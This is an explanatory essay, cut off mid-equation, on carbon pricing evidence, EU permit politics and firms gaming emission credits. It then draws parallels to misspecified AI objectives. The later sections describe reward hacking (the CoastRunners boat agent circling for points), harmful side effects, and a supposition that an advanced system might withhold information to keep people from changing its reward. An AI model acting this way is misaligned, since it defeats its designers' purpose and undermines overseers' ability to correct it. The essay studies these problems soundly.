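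In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Jonathan Colmer, Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls and Ulrich Wagner used data on individual companies to study French manufacturers. The EU's system covers plants whose boilers and furnaces exceed a certain size, so one firm can be regulated while a similar firm is not. Colmer and colleagues matched regulated firms with similar unregulated ones and tracked both before and after 2005. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14–16% relative to the others, mainly by investing in cleaner equipment. Their output and employment did not measurably shrink, and they did not appear to shift dirty production to other companies.

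The result is striking because permits were cheap for much of that time. Firms may have invested because they expected higher prices later. But the data end in 2012, and cuts that were profitable at €15 a tonne provide little evidence about the cost of eliminating the last emissions from a blast furnace.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt et al., 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 carbon prices and found that at least 17 had reduced emissions. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or from 4% to 15% after correcting for researchers' tendency to publish striking results more readily than null ones. Higher prices were not reliably associated with larger reductions. One explanation is that the cost of cutting emissions varies widely between places, so a low price in a Chinese province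 with many inefficient coal boilers can reduce emissions more than a high price on Swedish drivers.

An earlier review by the political scientist Jessica Green (2021) put the typical reduction at between 0% and 2% a year. That is closer to what Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found than it looks, because a price that lowers emissions by 1% a year for ten years reduces them by about 10% in total, near the middle of their range. In both reviews, carbon pricing reduces emissions but has so far been far too weak to bring them close to zero.

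### How much of the world pays

Most carbon prices are well below any mainstream estimate of the damage. The World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and trading systems, seven more than a year earlier. They cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. Spread over all emissions, including those that face no price, that is about $6 a tonne. Even the DICE model, with its high discount rate, puts the damage at $66. (The World Bank does not count ordinary fuel taxes, which also discourage driving.)

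Carbon pricing revenue reached $107 billion in 2025, up from less than $30 billion in 2016. It would be much higher if governments gave away fewer permits. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports that trading systems raised more than $80 billion of the total, 13% more than the year before. Carbon tax revenue fell by 20% to $27 billion, largely because Canada ended its carbon charge on fuel. Europe and Central Asia, where the average carbon price is $68 a tonne, collected more than 85% of the revenue. The average price is $11 in East Asia and the Pacific and $4 in Latin America.

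Permit prices also remain volatile. According to H2 Bulletin, they rose by 64% in South Korea over the past year and fell by 26% in New Zealand. A company that expects to take ten years to recover the cost of a cleaner furnace has to guess the permit price in each of those years.

### Innovation

Even a perfect carbon price would correct only one market failure. Suppose a company can develop a better battery for €10 million. It would earn €8 million, and rivals who copied the idea and their customers would gain another €12 million. The research is worth twice its cost, but the company won't do it. A carbon price raises what the company can earn, because customers will pay more for clean technology, but it doesn't stop rivals from copying.

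In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed how this problem can grow. In their model, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology, and each improvement builds on earlier ones in the same field. Fossil fuels have a head start, so improving them is more profitable and most scientists work on them, which widens the lead. Without intervention, the economy runs into an environmental disaster. If clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes, a temporary research subsidy can reverse the process, because once clean technology is ahead, scientists will choose to improve it without the subsidy. Delaying intervention makes the eventual switch slower and more expensive.

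The best policy in the model combines a research subsidy with a carbon tax. A tax alone can redirect research, but it has to be much higher than the damage justifies, and it shrinks the economy until clean technology catches up. The model also gives reason to worry about switching from coal to gas. In later work, Acemoglu, Aghion and two co-authors found that America's cheap shale gas lowered emissions at first but drew research away from renewables, which could raise emissions in the long run.

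Evidence from Europe suggests that a carbon price encourages innovation, but only modestly. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared companies in the EU's trading system with similar ones outside it. The system raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among regulated companies but by only about 1% across Europe, since most inventors work for firms that the system doesn't regulate. The cost of solar power has fallen by about 90% since 2010, due far more to German subsidies for solar electricity and Chinese investment in factories than to any carbon price.

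Subsidies cannot replace a carbon price. Cheap solar panels give a coal plant's owner no reason to run the plant less on a windless night, or to burn gas instead. Subsidies also lower the cost of energy, which encourages people to use more of it. And a government has to guess which technologies to subsidize, whereas a carbon price rewards any way of emitting less, including ones no official has thought of.

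### Canada and France

Canada's federal government introduced a charge on fuel in 2019 at C$20 a tonne. By 2024 it was C$80, which added about 18 cents to a litre of petrol. The government returned about 90% of the money to households, and a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 a year. The opposition Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax". When Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025, one of his first acts was to set the charge to zero from 1 April. British Columbia dropped its own consumer carbon tax on the same day. Large industrial emitters in Canada still pay for some of their emissions.

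Rebates of this kind leave most people better off. If the average household emits 8 tonnes and the tax is $50 a tonne, every household receives $400. A household that emits 5 tonnes pays $250 and gains $150. Poorer households usually use less energy, so most of them gain. But a poor rural family that drives long distances and heats with oil may emit 12 tonnes and lose $200. Such families are likely to be much more vocal in opposing the tax than the households that benefit are in supporting it.

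Many Canadians did not know they were receiving rebates from the carbon charge. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same people before and after the charge began and found that they greatly underestimated their rebates. Telling people the true amounts did little to increase support and may have deepened the divide between the parties. The rebates were easy to miss because they went into bank accounts only four times a year, whereas drivers saw the price of petrol every week.

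France's carbon tax rose from €7 a tonne in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018, with no rebate to households, and most of the revenue went into the general budget. Oil was expensive in 2018, and another tax increase was due in January 2019. In November 2018, hundreds of thousands of protesters in yellow vests blocked roads across the country, and the government froze the tax. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre then asked about 3,000 people whether they would accept a higher carbon tax if the state shared the revenue equally among all adults. Most said no. The researchers calculated that about 70% of households would have gained, but only 14% of respondents expected to.

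These cases suggest that a carbon tax on drivers and home heating is easy to attack, even when it is designed to be fair. Other carbon prices have lasted, including Sweden's tax, in place since 1991, and the EU's permit system, in place since 2005. In Washington State, voters rejected carbon taxes or fees in 2016 and 2018, but in 2024 they voted by a wide margin to keep a permit system that the legislature had passed in the meantime. Permits also raise the price of petrol, but the increase isn't listed separately on the receipt.

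Economists who design policy for efficiency usually ignore the chance of repeal, even though that chance can change which policy is best. A carbon tax of $80 that lasts six years cuts emissions less than one of $40 that lasts thirty, particularly from power stations and steelworks, whose owners have to plan decades ahead.

### The case against relying on a price

Stern and the American economist Joseph Stiglitz led an international commission that in 2017 recommended carbon prices of $50–100 a tonne by 2030, provided that governments adopted other policies as well. In *The social cost of carbon, risk, distribution, market failures* (2021), they criticised the whole approach of estimating the damage from a tonne and charging for it. They argued that the estimates leave out the most extreme risks, and that many market failures besides the externality hinder the shift away from fossil fuels.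 Banks, for example, are reluctant to lend for unfamiliar technology. Drivers hesitate to buy electric cars where there are no chargers, which in turn discourages companies from building them. Landlords have little incentive to insulate homes when their tenants pay the heating bills.

They propose that governments first choose a limit on warming, then find the mix of prices, regulation and public investment that meets it at the lowest cost. Stiglitz also argued in 2019 that a single carbon price for everyone may not be the best policy if the government cannot fully compensate poor people for higher fuel costs. Regulating power stations, for example, might cut emissions with less effect on household bills.

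In *Keep climate policy focused on the social cost of carbon* (2021), Joseph Aldy and colleagues replied that a government can't use a price calculated from a target to judge whether the target is worth meeting, and that a new government can change both. They preferred to improve the damage estimates. Another reply is that the other market failures exist but each should have its own remedy, such as research grants for inventors, public money for chargers and insulation standards for landlords. A carbon price makes all these remedies work better because it adds the cost of climate damage to tenants' heating bills and drivers' petrol bills.

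The case for charging every emitter the same price is weaker. It rests on the example of the paper mill and the cement works, where charging different prices wastes money, and that example ignores who pays. But once a government agrees to charge some emitters less, every industry has a reason to argue that it deserves the lower rate. Sweden's lower carbon tax rate for industry and the EU's free permits both began with such arguments.

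Stern and Stiglitz want a carbon price, and few of their critics think a price is enough. The two sides differ mainly on how to set the price and how much to spend on other measures. The world's average carbon price is $21, and both want it higher.

### The fight over the EU's permits

The EU reduces its cap every year by a percentage of a fixed baseline, currently 4.3% and due to rise to 4.4% in 2028. At that rate, the cap would reach zero around 2040. On 17 July 2026, the European Commission proposed reducing the cap more slowly, by 3.7% of the baseline a year from 2031 to 2035 and 1.7% a year from 2036 to 2040 (*Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review*, 2026). The cap would fall by 27% of the baseline over the decade, and the EU would keep issuing permits into the 2040s.

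The Commission argues that the current rate is unrealistic after 2030, and stricter than the EU's legal target of cutting emissions to 90% below their 1990 level by 2040. It also proposed to make these changes:

- Industries covered by the border charge would receive some free permits until 2038 instead of 2034, on condition that they invest an equal amount in cutting emissions within the EU.
- The reserve would withdraw surplus permits half as fast, at 12% a year instead of 24%.
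- National governments would have to spend half of their auction revenue on cutting emissions in the industries that pay for permits.
- From 2036, the EU could use a limited number of foreign carbon credits to allow more emissions at home.

Dwyer reports that ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, had written in March that the system was an "existential risk" to important industries, and that Italy had asked to suspend it. Spain, the Netherlands and five others urged the Commission not to gut it. The environmental group WWF estimates that the proposal would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes of emissions, while Michael Bloss, a Green member of the European Parliament, estimates 1.4 billion. At the American EPA's estimate of $190 in damage per tonne, the extra emissions would cause about $270 billion to $380 billion in damage.

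Industry complains about the cost, but Neder (2026), in *EU ETS amendments*, argues that this complaint is exaggerated for steel. Now that importers also pay for carbon, European steelmakers can raise their prices. The price of flat steel rose by €13 a tonne in January 2026, when the border charge took effect, which Neder says is well above the increase in the steelmakers' own carbon costs. The free permits they lost in 2026 were worth about €230 million, while iron and steel projects have received €776 million from an EU fund financed by permit sales. Neder's think tank, Sandbag, campaigns for a tighter cap, and one month's prices may have moved for other reasons. But the argument fits the theory that a charge on every seller raises the market price. The border charge doesn't help steelmakers who export, because their foreign customers can buy from rivals who pay nothing for carbon.

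Loosening the cap in the 2030s would also weaken the system now. Firms can save permits, so today's price depends on how scarce they expect permits to be later. A company deciding in 2027 whether to replace a blast furnace cares more about the carbon price in 2040 than about next year's. Companies that have already invested in clean production would lose part of their return, and others would learn that it is profitable to wait. The Commission could answer that a cap doesn't encourage investment if companies expect politicians to abandon it. A looser cap that survives may be more effective than a strict one that Italy and its allies succeed in suspending, though the concession may also encourage them to ask for another.

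On 22 October, the Parliament voted 474 to 82 for a measure, separate from the main reform, to give industry more free permits for 2026–2030, according to Votemap's *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030*. Its environment committee approved its version of the main reform on 7 December. Eunews' *Primo via libera dal Parlamento alla revisione dell'ETS* (2026) reports that the centre-right, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left agreed on a slower yearly reduction in the cap, but would require 75% of the revenue to go towards cutting emissions in the industries covered. Some centre-right members are still resisting the deal, according to Euronews' *EU carbon market reform survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026). National governments also have to agree.

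A second European trading system, for road fuel and heating, is due to start in 2028. It carries the same political risk as the French and Canadian taxes, because households will notice the cost directly. The EU plans to release 40 million extra permits if the price exceeds €45 a tonne, and to spend part of the revenue on vulnerable households. Several governments want to postpone the system, while eight others oppose any further delay, as Euronews' *Eight EU countries join forces to defend carbon market* (2026) reports.

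Each foreign credit is supposed to represent a tonne that someone outside the EU would have emitted but didn't. The credits are contentious because sellers of earlier ones found ways to get paid for cuts that were not real.

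## When firms game a carbon rule

Nobody can directly measure emissions that did not happen, so the seller of a carbon credit estimates a baseline, which is what it would have emitted without the payment, and subtracts what it did emit. If B is the baseline, E is actual emissions and p is the price of a credit, the seller earns

p(B − E)

It can earn more by lowering E, which is what the buyer wants, or by raising B, which does nothing for the climate.

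### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

AI researchers have the same problem with proxy objectives, the measurable stand-ins for what they want. One of them, Peter Eckersley, has compared failed market interventions with failed AI objectives. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races, but they rewarded it for points, which the game gives for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three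 targets kept reappearing, and it circled there without ever finishing. Its boat caught fire and rammed other boats, side effects its objective did not cover, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The researchers discovered this by watching it play, and suggested training such agents on human demonstrations or feedback as well as points.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that with enough optimisation, further gains on a proxy can make the real outcome worse, and that developers cannot tell in advance at what point this will start. Carbon regulators once had an easier task, because a few prices were enough to work out that point.

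### Credits for destroying HFC-23

The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let rich countries meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. About a third of the credits went to factories that make a refrigerant, HCFC-22. The process also produces a waste gas, HFC-23, and the Protocol's rules counted a tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Before the credits existed, factories in developing countries released all their HFC-23 into the air.

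In *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, the legal scholar Wara (2008) calculated what the credits were worth to a factory. Making each kilogram of refrigerant produced about 30 grams of HFC-23, equivalent to 351 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At €10 a credit, destroying that gas earned €3.51 and cost €0.09, while the refrigerant sold for about €1.60. If the refrigerant cost €1.60 to make, a factory could give it away and still make money once credits sold for more than about €4.80.

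The credits also rewarded inefficient production. The chemical company DuPont had reduced its HFC-23 to 1.3% of its refrigerant output at an American plant, whereas factories in developing countries reported 2–4%. A factory that cut its rate from 3% to 1.3% would have earned €1.52 in credits per kilogram of refrigerant instead of €3.51, a loss of about €2, which was more than the refrigerant sold for.

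DuPont urged the CDM's board to give credits only up to DuPont's own rate. The board set the limit at 3% instead, and admitted only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. The 19 factories that joined reported an average of 2.99%. Their output also grew by 50% during the baseline period, compared with the 33% analysts had predicted. Wara called this evidence circumstantial, since demand for refrigerant may have grown faster than expected.

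Comparing the same factories with and without credits is a better test. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that the factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it.

Environmental groups had been complaining for years. The Swiss group Noe21 asked in 2007 for a review of the rules, according to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?*. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, attacked the World Bank for defending the projects. Its *Ethically Bankrupt* (2010) reports that a World Bank fund had agreed to buy almost 130 million credits from two of the projects for €775 million.

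In June 2011 the EU banned HFC-23 credits from its trading system, starting in 2013. According to *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011*, the exceptional profits encouraged factories to make as much refrigerant as the rules would credit. The refrigerant also damages the ozone layer, and EU governments were paying developing countries to phase it out. The CDM's board tightened its rules too, but most factories never applied the new ones because demand for their credits had disappeared.

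The gaming may not have raised total emissions much. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) studied 12 projects in China and Mexico. The rules limited how much gas a factory could claim credits for, so a factory whose output would have grown anyway destroyed some gas without payment. The researchers estimate that these unpaid cuts nearly offset the false credits. The estimate depends on what the factories would have produced without the CDM, which nobody observed.

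Air measurements also suggest that the factories did destroy a lot of gas. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, found that measured and expected emissions of HFC-23 agreed closely from 1995 to 2014, a period that includes the years when auditors verified its destruction under the CDM. A gap opened in 2015. In 2023 the world emitted about 14,200 tonnes, at least 11,400 tonnes more than countries' reports imply. Factories may be destroying less than they report, or there may be an unknown source.

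Rich countries overpaid even for the real cuts. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year, while rich countries would probably pay €250–750 million for the credits. He suggested a fund that covers the cost of cutting emissions, as the Montreal Protocol's does. Such a fund would pay for a factory's incinerator, so the factory would gain nothing by producing more HFC-23 to burn.

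### The Russian plants

The Kyoto Protocol had a second credit system, Joint Implementation, for projects in countries with their own emission targets. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes two Russian chemical sites that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even more potent greenhouse gas.

At first, two of the three projects there followed the CDM's rules, including its limits on creditable waste. In June 2011 they dropped those limits and recalculated their credits back to January 2010. Waste production rose to record levels in the second quarter of 2011. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, which extra demand cannot explain. The third project never had such limits, and its waste also rose once it could earn credits. At one site, waste SF6 rose from 2% to 16.9%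 of useful output, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28–33 million credits too many, or 66–79% of all credits issued for periods without the limits. This is much stronger evidence than Wara had, because the waste increased just when the rules began to reward it.

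The auditor Bureau Veritas Certification had approved the figures. It did not object to the obvious incentive, or to reports that a plant had burned more HFC-23 than it produced. Another auditor had confirmed the original project documents, which said that the plants were already destroying some HFC-23 before they joined. Bureau Veritas then confirmed revised documents that said they were not.

The EU's ban stopped European companies from using the HFC-23 credits but did not cover SF6. "As researchers we can not prove the fraud," Kollmuss said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*.

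### How many credits were real

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combines 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which account for about a fifth of all credits issued. It divides each project's probable emission cuts by the number of credits the project received, and estimates that 812 million of the 972 million credits did not represent real cuts.

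| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Plants produced extra waste gas |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Baselines predicted too much clearing |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | Plants produced extra waste gas |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Sellers overstated use of the stoves and fuel savings |
| Wind power in China | 0% | Companies would probably have built the turbines anyway |
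| Forest management in the US | 0% | Owners enrolled forests they were already cutting lightly |

The 68% is less favourable than the estimate by Munnings and colleagues, but it relies on only a handful of plants. The two zeros mean that researchers found no statistically significant effect, which doesn't prove there was none. Estimates for single projects are also rough. Two teams studied the same 26 deforestation projects, and one found that 10.5% of the credits were real, while the other found 18.5%. Probst and colleagues still consider 812 million a minimum, because they did not count forests that later burned down or emission cuts claimed by two projects.

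Many of these credits were worthless even though nobody cheated. Suppose one forest stores 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare and another stores 120, and the regulator uses the regional average of 100 as the baseline for both. The baseline is 20 tonnes too high for the first forest and 20 too low for the second, so the errors would cancel out if both owners had to take part. But joining is voluntary, so only the owner with 120 tonnes signs up, and she sells 20 credits per hectare without changing anything. Economists call this adverse selection. It differs from gaming, in which a firm changes what it does to raise the measure, as the Russian plants did.

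Probst and colleagues recommend accepting only types of project that clearly need the money, and giving sellers less freedom to choose their own assumptions. Verra and the Gold Standard, which both certify credits, no longer accept wind farms in most countries. A newer certifier, the Global Carbon Council, still accepts them, so a developer can take its project there instead.

### Volkswagen

From 2008, Volkswagen committed fraud by selling diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. These gases mainly harm people nearby rather than the climate, but the rule had the same weakness as the carbon credits, because regulators wanted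 clean air on the streets but measured exhaust in a laboratory.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015 and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. The affair has cost the company more than €30 billion. The EU added road tests to its requirements in 2017.

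Carmakers also gamed Europe's carbon dioxide tests, often legally. For example, they could submit an unusually light version of a car or overinflate its tyres. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the West Virginia study, found that new cars' emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and about 40% in 2015. The EU has since introduced a more realistic test, and new cars now record how much fuel they use.

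### Taxing the fuel

Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide in any car, because the amount depends on the carbon in the fuel. A government can therefore collect a carbon tax from refineries, mines and importers without testing cars in a laboratory or measuring their exhaust. Gilbert Metcalf and David Weisbach estimated in 2009 that the United States could cover about 80% of its greenhouse gas emissions by taxing a few thousand companies.

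A tax also needs no baseline. An emitter pays the tax rate times its emissions, and can pay less only by emitting less or by hiding emissions. At €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a refrigerant factory would owe €117,000 for each tonne of HFC-23 it released. Destroying that tonne costs about €2,950 by Wara's figures, so the factory would destroy the gas and would also have an incentive to produce less of it.

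Supporters of carbon taxes can therefore object that the scandals discredit offsets and laboratory tests, not carbon pricing. They are largely right about fossil fuels. People can still evade a fuel tax through fraud, such as smuggling, but the tax gives no one a reason to create pollution.

The objection is weaker for emissions that do not come from burning fuel, such as methane leaks, industrial gases and cleared forests, because somebody has to measure or estimate them before a government can tax them. Exemptions also make gaming possible again. In 2009 American paper mills added diesel to a wood by-product that they had burned for decades, because a tax credit for alternative fuels applied only to mixtures with fossil fuel. International Paper collected about $2 billion. If the EU counts foreign credits towards its climate target from 2036, as the Commission has proposed, whether it really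 meets the target will depend partly on the baselines used for those credits.

### Audits and liability

Auditors are unlikely to catch gaming if the firms they inspect choose and pay them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Such checks work best against false readings. In Russia, the plants would have earned too many credits even if the gas they destroyed had been measured accurately, because they really had produced it.

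Joint Implementation was supposed to deter false credits by requiring a country to cancel one of its own emission permits for every credit it issued. A country that issued false credits would then have to make extra cuts elsewhere. But Russia's and Ukraine's industries had shrunk after the collapse of the Soviet Union, leaving both countries with far more permits than they needed. They could cancel some without cutting emissions. Kollmuss and colleagues found that about 95% of the credits came from countries with large surpluses, and that about three quarters of all credits probably did not represent additional cuts. They estimate that the system may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

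## Misspecified objectives in AI

The Russian plants produced extra waste gas because under the rules they earned money by destroying it. A coal plant that faces no carbon price does damage because its accounts leave out the climate, rather than because it exploits a rule. AI systems can cause harm in the same way. Objective misspecification is a difference between the objective that designers give a system and what the people it affects value. In its simplest form, the objective leaves out something those people value.

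### The vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. This is a side effect, a change an AI agent makes to parts of the world that its objective does not include. The designers could penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but they would also have to think of everything else it might damage, such as walls, furniture and electrical sockets.

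Amodei and colleagues wrote that an objective that covers one task may implicitly express indifference to everything else. The harm can therefore be far greater than the gain. If a robot loses a hundredth of a point for each second it takes, but nothing for breaking a €500 vase in its path, it will destroy the vase to avoid a two-second detour and save two hundredths of a point. Similarly, a firm that faces no carbon price can do climate damage that far exceeds what it saves by emitting.

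Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. But there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, so they called avoiding side effects "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities".

### Penalties for changing the world

Designers could penalise a robot for any change to its surroundings instead of listing every vase it must not break. The simplest penalty grows with the difference between the room now and the room at the start, but this gives the robot a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, such as people moving their own furniture. A better penalty is based on the difference between what happens and what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying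 a heavy box may drop it. The result also depends on how designers measure change, since a spinning fan can count as either staying the same or constantly changing.

An impact penalty has the same weakness as a carbon credit, because both rely on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A carbon tax needs no such baseline, but only because regulators already know which gas to charge for, whereas an impact penalty is meant to prevent harms that nobody has listed.

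Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent's influence over its surroundings, measured by "empowerment", which is roughly how much information the agent's choice of actions carries about what happens next. This measure can miss how large an effect is. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. A penalty on empowerment could also lead a robot to break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

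Another remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its objective and have it assume that large changes are more likely to be bad than good. For example, an action might gain the agent 1 point on its task but disturb an object that it estimates has a 10% chance of being worth 50 points to somebody. The expected loss is 5 points, so the agent leaves the object alone. If it put the chance at 1%, the expected loss would be half a point and it would go ahead. The designers still have to supply sensible probabilities and a baseline from which to measure change.

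*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want to do something else in the same place later. The agent earns a bonus for keeping possible future goals within reach. A goal that would take n steps adds γⁿ to the bonus, where γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.9, a goal five steps away adds 0.59 and an impossible one adds nothing. An agent that breaks the vase therefore loses the bonus for every future task that involves the vase.

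The bonus has an advantage over a simple penalty for irreversible actions because it depends on how much damage the agent does. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, which is irreversible and already triggers the simple penalty, so the agent loses nothing more under that penalty if it also sets the kitchen on fire.

But the bonus can encourage interference. When a person is about to eat some food, every future task involving that food is about to become impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore changed the contribution of each goal to

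min(γⁿ, γᵐ)

where m is the number of steps the goal would take if the agent had done nothing. If the person would have eaten the food anyway, γᵐ is zero and the agent gains nothing by saving it. The researchers proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in environments without chance events. In small simulated worlds, their agent avoided both side effects and interference.

They left open how to choose the baseline in general, but showed that its timing matters. In one example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the comparison restarts at every step, the broken vase becomes the default outcome as soon as the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close it. They recommended comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start.

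### Incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats the welfare theorems of economics as results about alignment. The efficient outcome in the first theorem maximises a measure of social welfare in which each person's weight depends on what she owned at the start. Under the second theorem, a society can reach whatever distribution it prefers by first changing who owns what and then letting people trade. On this reading, a missing market for climate damage is a failure of alignment.

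They then compared designing an AI system with writing a contract. An ideal contract would specify what the hired person receives for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't state what both parties understand, that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas.

Economists have several explanations for incomplete contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield matched each to a reason why AI designers misspecify rewards. People who draft contracts can't think of every contingency, and AI designers fail to foresee side effects. Drafting more terms costs money, and so does engineering a more detailed reward. Some terms are useless because no court could verify the facts they depend on, and designers can't implement some rewards because nobody has solved the learning problem involved.

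Other gaps are deliberate. The parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate once they know more, just as designers may plan to revise a reward. Contracting parties and designers may also leave a gap for a third party, such as a judge, to fill. A party to a contract may also keep quiet about a contingency for strategic reasons. The parallel in AI is less direct because designers don't bargain with their machines. But designers sometimes hide information from a system so that it learns better, and an advanced system might withhold information to keep people from changing its reward.

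The price of coal has left out climate damage for more than one of these reasons. No one in the 1740s foresaw the warming. People now know about it, but the cost of reaching an agreement and opposition from those who would have to pay keep the damage out of most prices.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Contracts are incomplete too, but they work because law and custom supply the missing terms. A removal firm's contract needn't mention vases, because the firm knows it may have to pay for any it breaks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to fill gaps in the same way. When a system's reward differs from what people value, the conflict is similar to one between an employee and her employer, because each side can gain at the other's expense. The employee differs from the AI system in that she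 had aims of her own before anyone hired her.

### A model of an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission becomes costly. They describe the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, which are all the things a person cares about. Her welfare, U(s), rises with each of them. Resources are limited, which they write as

C(s) ≤ 0

where C also rises with each attribute. Once all the resources are in use, more of one thing means less of another. Each attribute i has a minimum, bᵢ. The designer gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

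Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not have converged.

The main example in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. In the simulation, total welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the proxy consists of any other pair of attributes.

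People do not necessarily end up worse off under the first theorem, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss, which is that for every welfare level u, the set of feasible states with welfare of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. If this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push welfare below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it fails, a robot can pursue at least one incomplete proxy to the limit without causing unlimited loss. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

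A case with two goods shows the difference. Let x + y ≤ 10, with no minimum for either. If welfare is x + y, a robot that maximises x can raise it to a million while y falls to almost minus a million, and welfare stays at 10. The states with welfare of at least 5 form an endless strip, so the set is not compact. Now let welfare be

−2^(−x) − 2^(−y)

so that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Welfare is about −0.06 when x and y are both 5. It falls to about −1 at (10, 0) and −1,024 at (20, −10), and has no lower limit. Economists usually assume diminishing returns of this kind, so the condition isn't exotic. Few real quantities can fall forever, however, and in practice the size of the loss depends on how bad the minimum is.

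### Output and climate

The model also applies to an economy that produces output, x, and has a climate of quality y. Let the resource limit be

x² + y² ≤ 100

with neither quantity negative, and let welfare be x + y. The economy starts at x = 5 and y = 8.66, where all its resources are in use, and then maximises x alone.

| Output x | Climate y | Welfare x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
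| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.66 | 5.00 | 13.66 |
| 9.50 | 3.12 | 12.62 |
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

At the start, a small increase in output reduces climate by only 0.58 units for each unit of output gained. The loss reaches one unit of climate per unit of output when output is 7.07, where welfare peaks. The last half unit of output reduces climate by more than three units. People remain better off than at the start until output passes 8.66, nearly three quarters of the way through the increase. Good early results are therefore weak evidence that an objective is safe to keep pursuing.

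### Adding the missing term

Suppose that a government charges the producers t for each unit of climate they use up. They now maximise

x − t(8.66 − y)

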